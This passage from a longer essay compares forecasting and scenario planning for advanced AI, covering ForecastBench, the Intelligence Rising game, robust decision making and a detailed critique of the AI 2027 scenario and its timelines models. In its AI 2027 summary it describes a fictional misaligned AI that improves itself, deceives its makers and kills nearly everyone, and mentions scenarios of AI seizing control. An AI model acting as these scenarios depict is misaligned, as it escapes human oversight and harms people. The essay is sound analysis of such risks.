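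On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site, human or AI, had clearly beaten someone who simply copied that price. The leading AI system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, and their tie on these questions may mostly reflect that both stay near the market price.

Metaculus' tournaments avoid both problems, because the professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The best reading of the combined results is that AI and professional forecasters are roughly equal on short-range questions. Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks AI is close to doing so, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

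AI parity with human forecasters matters to funders because AI forecasts are cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. For every grant application, a foundation could get forecasts of what would happen with and without the grant. It would then have less reason to pay for another platform where volunteers submit forecasts.

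Someone still has to choose good questions when forecasts are cheap, and nobody has scored these systems on events decades away. Alexander also asked them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside what they were good at and did not give up hope. He had some grounds for this, because AI specialists had done better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions. But the two percentages gave the treaty's supporters little help with their next task, working out what would have to change in Washington and Beijing before either government would sign.

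## Role-play games and scenario planning about advanced AI

Players of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to build advanced AI, have to negotiate treaties of that kind themselves. The game grew out of an exercise that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute tried in July 2017 with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox then developed it with a grant from the effective altruist Long Term Future Fund. People in the AI safety community were therefore doing and funding scenario work while the community focused mostly on forecasts.

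*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early sessions, with 3 to 70 players each. At first, players chose their own roles and could try anything. The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

The designers also cite some evidence that role-play can improve forecasts. In that research, experts and novices both did badly at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and argued with each other did much better. Researchers could check those predictions against the actual decisions, which nobody can do yet for a game about transformative AI.

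### How a round works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version of the game. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects. Teams can keep their choices secret. After every team has chosen, the facilitator resolves all the choices at once, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain.

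In a single turn, China's team might order its hackers to copy Alphabet's research while publicly proposing a safety treaty. Alphabet's team might sign the treaty and secretly continue the research it bans.

In the game, AI advances along two tracks, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error. At the highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

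### What the designers learned

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of delaying its system because of imminent safety concerns, but no team chose to delay. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

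The games that went well usually involved cooperation between governments, and often a pause before AI reached its most advanced stage. Treaties that teams negotiated in a hurry near the end mostly failed. For someone who wants a treaty, this is more useful than a 1% forecast, because it suggests working on trust and verification years before anyone needs them.

But a pattern in a game can come from its rules. The designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated or planned early, so it is not surprising that governments usually fell behind. The same three people designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included players who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, and generals or Chinese officials might have played very differently.

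The game's designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly to show players that AI might advance sooner than they expected. By 2024 the designers had found, to their chagrin, that this pace was surprisingly accurate. They can't claim much credit for foresight, since they chose the pace for teaching, but a planner who had prepared for the game's timeline would have done better than one who relied on the designers' forecasts.

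AI companies hosted four of the games and insurers two. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mainly describe the benefits as changes in players' beliefs, such as more humility about planning, rather than later decisions by companies or governments. These reported changes are based on the facilitators' impressions. A separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way in 2024.

A forecaster could also object that almost any future would resemble one of 43 stories. The recurring patterns are easier to test. For example, anyone could score the forecast that, before 2030, no leading AI company will postpone a finished system for six months on safety grounds.

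### A panel's ranking of methods

Gruetzemacher also led the 2020 Delphi study on how to forecast AI progress. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), which he wrote with David Paradice, proposed using scenario methods to map the technical routes to human-level AI. The Delphi panel rated methods from 1 to 5, and five to nine experts rated each method below.

| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
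|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 |

The panel rated scenario analysis as more important than prediction markets or forecasting tournaments, which attracted much of the funding for forecasting. But the panel was small and its members disagreed widely, so the differences in ratings could easily be due to chance. The top-rated method was a "hybrid" that combined statistics with expert judgment, as Cotra's compute model already did, so its rating doesn't settle the matter either.

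Gruetzemacher and colleagues based a research agenda on these ratings and recommended a wide variety of methods. They also suggested surveying policy professionals and executives about which past forecasts would have been useful to them. This would have been an easy way to find out whether forecasts help with decisions, and a similar survey could have covered scenarios.

### Too many combinations

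Scenario planners who try to cover everything that matters about AI soon have more scenarios than they can read. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) tried to solve this problem with a survey. They chose 14 variables, such as how fast AI improves, who builds it and how governments cooperate. Four had four possible values and ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

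They collected 42 surveys rating the impact of each value and 79 rating its likelihood. They removed contradictory pairs of values, averaged the ratings for each remaining pair, and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores. The groups became four scenarios, including "accelerating change" and "shadow intelligent networks".

Respondents gave a very fast takeoff the highest impact rating, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of only 45. They rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in under 20 years at 42, in 20–40 years at 66, and in over 40 years at 43. Those ratings add up to 151, much like the totals that Tetlock's experts gave for Canada. Kilian and colleagues had asked people to rate each value separately, so the ratings may not be probabilities, but then it is unclear what a likelihood of 66 means. Grouping pairs by score is also questionable, because two developments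 can get similar ratings without being likely to occur together.

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research organization working on AI risk, discussed this study in his February 2024 case for scenario planning. Ten years after Naik's plea at MIRI, he had much more evidence against relying on forecasts, including the effect of wording on expert surveys and the deadlock in the existential risk tournament. He also cited Metaculus' Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, which is not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. He thought scenarios could help forecasters too, by showing which questions were worth forecasting.

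Katzke thought the survey's four scenarios were only as reliable as the expert forecasts behind them. A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post objected that experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about what would follow from an early or late arrival. Katzke accepted this in principle, but pointed out that 14 variables form 91 pairs and doubted that experts would agree about enough of them.

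His own, smaller example combined three dates for AGI (in about 5 years, in about 20 years, or much later) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, giving nine scenarios. A planner has to consider the combinations because the better date can depend on how hard safety is. Someone who looked only at the date might prefer a later one, but if safety turned out to be easy, an earlier date could be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. In its notes on the post, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of ten variables with five values each, which produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios.

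Planners have several ways to reduce the number:

- They can study one variable at a time. Two researchers did this for European competition law under 486 combinations of AI developments, but the method misses effects like the one in Katzke's example.
- They can rule out contradictions. Excluding one impossible pair of values from the ten-variable set removes 5⁸ = 390,625 scenarios, or 4% of the total.
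- They can draw a diagram of how the variables affect each other and the risk of catastrophe. One team did so with 26 variables, but a single wrong arrow could mislead anyone who relied on the result.
- They can keep only the scenarios that are most likely, most severe or most relevant to whoever is planning.

Keeping only the "most likely" scenarios amounts to making a forecast. Katzke partly accepted this, writing that few strategies will work in every scenario and that planners will have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

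In April 2024, Convergence Analysis published *AI Clarity*, a research agenda that called scenario planning "underrepresented in AI safety" and promised to test strategies against a range of scenarios. It was meant to improve government policies and funding choices, but did not name a particular law or grant. CFG, a European think tank, later published a more manageable set of five scenarios, *Advanced AI possible futures*. They differ in whether AI advances quickly or gradually and whether one actor or several control it, and each has two endings. The scenarios support some advice that doesn't depend on which future arrives, such as strengthening cybersecurity and public institutions, though a government might well have decided to do that without them.

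### RAND's exercises and its 2026 review

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior American officials facing a crisis that involves advanced AI. The format comes from exercises that RAND ran in the 1990s on nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks. In the original version, players first dealt with a crisis set some years in the future. They then returned to the present and discussed what the government could do to prevent the crisis or prepare for it, which connected the story to decisions that officials could make. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials who have played then act differently, since governments seldom explain what led to a decision.

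In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend using different evidence to decide when to act on different policies. They say governments should adjust security measures when AI gains a dangerous ability, such as helping hackers more than defenders. They also say that programs for displaced workers can wait until AI visibly affects employment, and that investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about AGI timelines.

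The review also proposes rethinking any plan that assumes AGI is far away once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. This trigger is more useful to an official than a median date, but a forecaster couldn't score it until someone defined "substantially", and the AI companies have most of the relevant data. Sarma and colleagues want those companies to develop standard measures of this automation now. They also concede that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

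### Robust decision making

A trigger is useful only if planners know what would make their plan fail. Robust decision making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, helps them find out. Analysts start with a proposed plan and build a computer model of how its results depend on factors nobody can predict. They test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors and look for what the failures have in common. Then they improve the plan and test it again. The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation used the method in its 2012 study of water supply and demand in the Colorado River basin.

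In a small version of the labor ministry's problem, suppose the ministry chooses automatic unemployment insurance and sets aside enough money to support 20% of office workers for 12 months. The share who lose their jobs could range from 5% to 40%, in steps of 5 points, and the time they need to find new work could range from 3 to 24 months, in steps of 3. That makes 8 × 8 = 64 futures. The money runs out whenever the percentage times the number of months is above 240.

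| | Futures in which the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 30 of 64 |
| Plan with an emergency loan that doubles the money | 13 of 64 |

In all 30 futures where the original plan fails, at least 15% of office workers lose their jobs and need at least 9 months to find new ones. Only 6 other futures meet both conditions. The ministry now has a scenario worth preparing for and two numbers to watch, and it didn't have to choose in advance which scenarios to write.

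Nobody has claimed that the 64 futures are equally likely, so the 30 failures don't mean that the plan has a 47% chance of failing. Robust decision making leaves probabilities until the end, when the ministry has to judge whether mass layoffs followed by long unemployment are likely enough to justify the cost of arranging a loan. Officials may be able to agree on that even if they can't agree on a date for AGI.

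The method partly answers the complaint that scenarios can't be shown wrong. The ministry claims that its plan works throughout a stated range of futures, and anyone can refute this by finding a future in that range where the plan fails. The model is harder to check, because engineers understand how rainfall fills a reservoir much better than anyone understands how AI will affect employment. Analysts could start with an existing model such as Epoch AI's GATE, but they would need to try several models, since experts disagree about how the economy would respond as well as about the numbers.

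### Adding scored questions to scenarios

Most scenario teams have no such model but still have to decide which scenario should get funding first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, notes that scenarios of AI catastrophe have become increasingly sophisticated. But researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to these scenarios or comparing their importance, which makes the scenarios hard to use for setting priorities.

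J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock had suggested a solution in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. A team would write its scenarios and then use Tetlock's clusters of precise, shorter-term questions to tell which one was unfolding. Forecasters would assign probabilities to the answers.

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus published a five-step procedure for doing this. In one example, they ask how AI will change now that companies have released agents as desktop products. The details below are invented to show what a team might do with that question.

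1. The team agrees on the decision, the deadline and who will use the results. A civil service might need to decide by next spring whether to let its staff use the agents.
2. The team writes scenarios and breaks them down into driving forces, signals and questions. In one story, workers hand most of their routine tasks to agents. In another, employers remove the agents after a series of security failures. A question that separates the two is "Will at least five of the 50 largest American employers ban desktop agents by the end of 2027?"
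3. The team arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driving force, and puts the most important first.
4. The team updates the stories as forecasts change and answers come in.
5. The team briefs the decision-makers and repeats the exercise in time for the next round of planning.

RAND and Metaculus select questions by their value of information, which is how much knowing the answer is likely to improve a decision. We can calculate it for the labor ministry's original choice between the emergency fund and automatic insurance. Suppose officials put the chance of rapid replacement at 40%. They would choose the insurance, because its expected score is 5.5 and the fund's is 4.6.

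They could instead wait a year to see whether AI agents can finish multiweek software projects. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the agents can. That result would raise the probability of rapid replacement to 70%, and the ministry would switch to the fund, with an expected score of 7.3. If the agents can't, the probability would fall to 20%, and the ministry would keep the insurance, with an expected score of 5. The average is 0.4 × 7.3 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.92, which is 0.42 points more than the expected score from choosing now, so waiting makes sense if the delay would lower the score by less than that. A question that could only move the probability to 35% or 45% would not raise the expected score, because the ministry would choose the insurance either way.

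Many of the AI questions on forecasting platforms would probably fail this test, so the calculation could save forecasters a lot of work. The combined method is still weak where it relies on probabilities that are hard to score. Forecasters can get a Brier score for the 40% chance that agents will finish such projects, but the 70% and 20% figures matter just as much and depend on someone's theory of how software skills lead to mass layoffs. Nobody can score those two figures until it is clear whether the layoffs happened, and even then there would be only one case.

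Good scores on the questions would not show that the team had written the right scenarios either. If a war cut off the supply of chips and no scenario included a war, the ministry would be unprepared even if the forecasts about desktop agents were perfectly calibrated. Forecasters who start without scenarios can miss the war just as easily, since they too answer only the questions someone has thought to ask.

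RAND and Metaculus present their method as exploratory, and their desktop-agent example produces a map of questions rather than a decision. An agency that tried the method could write down its preferred plan beforehand and compare it with the one it chose afterward. The companies and governments that play Intelligence Rising could do the same. The comparison would show whether the exercise had changed the plan, though not whether the new plan was better.

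## AI 2027, a scenario built on forecasts

In April 2025, a year before RAND and Metaculus published their procedure, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, the best-known attempt to combine a scenario with numerical forecasts. It is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027, and five supplements give the forecasts behind it. *AI 2027* became the most widely read forecast from the AI safety community, which had put most of its effort into probabilities and dates.

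### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried the approach four years earlier, for a workshop on short fictional accounts of AI's future. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, observed that most authors start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He had meant to go on to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he wrote when he announced *AI 2027*.

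Because each year builds on the one before, the events in such a history support each other more than separate predictions would. But each added detail still makes the whole story less likely, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had sometimes included something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. Anyone who criticized him for this, he wrote, should produce an equally detailed account from 2021 that had turned out more accurate. It is reasonable to judge a forecaster against rivals instead of against perfection, but he had few rivals because few people wrote such accounts.

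Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that nearly everything in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was right, with some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. A footnote in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* counts the rise of chatbots among his successes, along with models that reason step by step and use more computation to answer harder questions. These predictions are impressive for 2021, but the verdicts come from Kokotajlo's own team and from Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. A story also can't be given a Brier score, so any judgment of its accuracy depends on which details the reader counts.

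### How the team wrote the story

Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who had a good forecasting record. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

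In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Lifland explains why the team wrote a scenario. People often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen, so the team wanted to give them a specific account to dispute or build on. The team also expected a story to hold readers better than an abstract argument. They again wrote one period after another and then revised, drawing on trends, expert comments and, as Lawfare noted when it interviewed them, tabletop exercises.

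In the story, AI speeds up progress in AI software by 50% by early 2026. A year later OpenBrain, an invented American company, has almost automated its coding, and China steals its leading model. OpenBrain's AI then helps build better versions of itself, and by December 2027 it far surpasses the best people at every kind of mental work. It is also misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. A former employee leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they continue at full speed, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other they pause for a few months and rebuild the AI more safely. People keep control of it, though very few of them may end up holding power.

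On the main questions, AI 2027 is meant to describe what its team thought most likely. Doing that for every event would have made the story too calm. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few shocks.

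The authors thought the race ending was more likely, and wrote the other mainly to find out what success would require. Wack's team had written Shell's B family of scenarios for a similar reason. The authors also tried a version in which people had more than a few months to make the AI safe, but could not find politics that seemed realistic. Lifland adds that the race ending alone would have made them look more certain of disaster than they were.

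The 2027 date was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the project began in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The team kept the original dates because delaying the events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story, whereas a model like Cotra's is much easier to update. The supplement on timelines came late in the project, and Lifland describes it mainly as an explanation of the authors' reasoning.

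### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The supplement relies on work by the evaluator METR, which times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. The systems nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a few seconds, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to find a system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so it completed about four in five of the tasks that took people that long, regardless of its own speed.

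*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports that the 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. From 2024 on, it doubled about every 3.5 months, though METR had few data points for that period.

The measure depends on which people and tasks METR chooses. Its testers were competent but not always experts, and they had not seen the code before. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's set. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it seems to be two or three times shorter. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so a forecaster who picked different tasks could get a date more than a year earlier or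 later.

### From task length to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wanted to know when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They define this as a system the company could run as 30 copies for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power. Each copy must do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland thought such a system would need an 80% horizon of ten working years on tasks like METR's. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and with 2,000 hours in a working year, Lifland's threshold is about 16.3 doublings away and Jurkovic's about 9.9.

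They put the doubling time at 4.5 months as of March 2025. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant and a 10% chance that it would lengthen. He gave the remaining 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a* months.

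The table shows when this simple calculation reaches each threshold.

| Doubling time | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months | December 2030 | September 2034 |
| Always 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The accelerating version brings Lifland's date forward by three years and makes the disagreement about thresholds matter much less, because the later doublings take so little time. The date is also sensitive to the 10% figure. AI would reach Lifland's threshold in about June 2029 if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and in about July 2027 if each took 15% less.

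The full model ran many simulations, varying most of these inputs. It added time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and assumed that AI would speed up research in the meantime. Both authors got a median of 2027, but Lifland's 80% interval was 2025 to 2039.

Lifland trusted a second model more. It started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for further obstacles, such as working in very large codebases. His median from that model was 2028. After considering factors that neither model covered, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028. Three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch settled on 2033.

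One argument for acceleration is that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland also argues that an AI that beats the best people at everything would succeed at tasks of almost any length, so its horizon would be practically infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the growth must speed up at some point. But this argument doesn't show that it will speed up before 2030.

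### titotal's objections

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the model's code and equations and calls them "pretty bad". If the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number, which makes no sense as a length of time.

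The starting point therefore matters little. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which put AI about 36 doublings further back. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. AI 2027 also treated the 10% figure as certain, although few inputs affected the result more.

titotal disputed the argument about skills too. An amateur can often do a one-week job by following tutorials, but a one-year job usually takes someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. METR's data couldn't settle the matter. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to its 11 data points, and both fitted closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

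The critique also found problems with how the team had presented its work. The team fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but its second model used dates chosen by judgment. A graph on the website, which Alexander and Kokotajlo also shared, showed METR's data beside a rising line that the model had not produced. The graph's caption also misstated how much easier each doubling got, giving 15% instead of 10%.

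Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph was misleading and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They disagreed that modelers should leave out factors they have no data on. They still thought that theirs was the best published timelines model and that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson. The revision pushed the medians of his two models back by 18 and 15 months. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a coding error that had made the median about nine months too early.

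Other writers took positions in between. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* calls some of titotal's demands for a close match with past data excessive. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's critique, and its author had also been suspicious enough of the accelerating curve to give it a probability of about zero.

titotal was right about the main point. The data could not tell the authors which curve to use, so the early date came mostly from their beliefs about how AI learns long tasks. They were entitled to those beliefs, but a graph with data points on it made them look like measurements.

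METR's later results give AI 2027 some support. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Doubling every 4.5 months for fourteen months would have produced about 2 hours and 10 minutes, and the accelerating version about 2 hours and 54 minutes. But a constant doubling time of a little under four months fits just as well, and it would put Lifland's threshold in mid-2030.

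### Too much detail

Some readers on LessWrong doubted that anyone could foresee so much, since each added event makes the whole story less likely. Lifland accepts that most of the specific events are improbable. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story. He also thinks a misaligned AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources. But he thinks specific guesses are useful because critics can correct them.

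The planners' reply to Yudkowsky also applies to some of the story's lessons. For example, the theft of OpenBrain's model would be just as good a reason to improve security at AI companies if the thief were a criminal gang in 2029. The extinction ending is different, because readers who take the 2030 massacre as a firm prediction will overestimate the authors' confidence in it.

### One path with two endings

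A foresight professional would have a different complaint, that *AI 2027* mostly follows one path. CFG, the European think tank that wrote five scenarios about advanced AI, distinguishes Kokotajlo's 2021 essay from sets with several branches, such as Shell's, because the essay follows a single path. *AI 2027* forks only near the end. Until the committee votes in late 2027, both versions have the same rate of progress, the same theft and the same misaligned AI.

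The labor ministry in the earlier example could not use the story to choose between its two plans. Both endings are versions of rapid replacement, so the story leaves out futures in which AI stalls or employers are slow to adopt it. The fork is more useful to someone preparing for the vote, such as an official working out who should sit on the committee and what evidence of misalignment it should see.

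The authors had not planned to write a full set of scenarios. They hoped that others would respond with their own, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. The team has since written some itself. According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, these include a story in which the head of an AI company quietly seizes power and one in which several superhuman AIs compete for control. In October 2025 the team published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which calls for "concrete stress-testing" of policy proposals. Shell's planners had asked the company's managers to test their strategies in much the same way.

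The title also drew an objection. An early reader, cited in *Comments on AI 2027*, thought it odd to name the project after a year earlier than the forecasters' own medians. The reader worried that if nothing dramatic happened in 2027, the public would dismiss the warning just before it was needed. One author replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each of the timeline forecasters. The median can still be later, because a forecaster who thinks AI might take decades spreads the remaining probability over many later years. A footnote explained the difference, but it was less memorable than the title.

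Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on 2027 more than the team expected. He thought this was partly useful, because many readers learned that AI could advance very quickly. Wack had wanted Shell's scenarios to have proper names, and a name such as "The Race" would have been just as memorable without giving a year.

### A date that moved away and came back

On December 31, 2025, the team replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures Model. It links time horizons to effective compute, the measure Cotra and Davidson had used, instead of directly to calendar time. AI progress in the model therefore slows if companies can no longer increase their spending and hiring as quickly, and speeds up if AI takes over research. Lifland gave a 90% probability to accelerating horizons but no longer treated the rate of acceleration as certain.

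The new model also has a slightly easier first milestone than the superhuman coder. This milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's forecasts for the automated coder, and Lifland gave his AGI forecasts to AXRP.

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Automated coder (median) | AGI (median) |
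|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Not given | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Not given | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Not given |

The January figures made headlines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected superintelligence in 2034. Lifland said some journalists had mistaken his own results, displayed on the model's front page, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and his most likely year was 2028 or 2029. His median had moved by two years, a small shift compared with the width of his distribution, but a reader who remembered only "2027" could easily think he had abandoned the forecast.

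In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", or how much faster people work with AI's help. On November 10 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is the rapid self-improvement that OpenBrain's AI goes through in the story.

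In under a year, the team had moved its expectations later and then back to 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and AI did advance quickly in 2026. But a government can't rebuild its plans every few months. If it had relaxed in January because the date had moved to 2030, it would have lost most of a year of preparation, which it could have avoided by keeping a plan for 2027 alongside its others.

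### How events compare with the story

The first check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, which put the real world about a month behind. These were the easiest predictions to verify, according to the paper.

The team graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. One critic noted that this average relied heavily on measures such as test scores and data center construction. AI companies' revenue had reached about 80% of the predicted level, but uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, had reached only about 17%. The story depends on uplift more than on anything else, because AI can't improve itself within a year without a large speedup. A fair reader could have concluded at that point that the world resembled *AI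 2027* but lacked the research speedup that drives its plot.

Later evidence fits the scenario better. METR's time horizons kept growing fast, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much more quickly in early 2026. That change would be what Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted if AI's help with research caused it, but it would be much weaker evidence of self-improvement if OpenAI was only catching up.

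The most important predictions can't be checked yet. As of early December 2026, the scenario's superhuman coder isn't due for some months, and the leak, the vote and superintelligence come later in 2027. The predictions that have been accurate so far mostly concern trends already visible in 2025. They show that the authors understood the industry well, but are weak evidence about whether AI will deceive its makers or how a government would react.

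### Who read it, and why

A few weeks after publication, the team reported almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 views of one podcast interview. Its members also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A video about the story later drew millions of views. Lifland had expected much less, and put the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

The story also reached people in government. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the story. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Sarma and colleagues thank him for feedback on RAND's review of AGI forecasting. This is better evidence of access than most AI forecasters can offer, but nobody has identified a law or budget that changed because of the story.

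In July 2026, the team published its next large project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, for people who might change the outcome. It describes the United States and China agreeing to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on safety. Even in this slower future, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Rodriguez and Cox stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. A planner could still compare it with *AI 2027* to find policies that make sense in both.

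titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The narrative probably did more to attract readers. Lifland credits much of the success to Alexander, who spent far less time on the project than the main authors but made the text engaging. The equations can't have mattered much to most people, since Lifland moved his models' medians back by more than a year within about five weeks and the story kept spreading.

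Numbers did help the authors seem credible. Newspapers and podcast hosts introduced Lifland through his forecasting record and Kokotajlo through his 2021 predictions, and an equally gripping story by an unknown novelist would hardly have received as much attention. The model mattered most to specialists, who could find its errors and propose better assumptions. It also influenced its own team, as the timelines work was largely why Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 before publication, though the story still had AI overtake humans in 2027.
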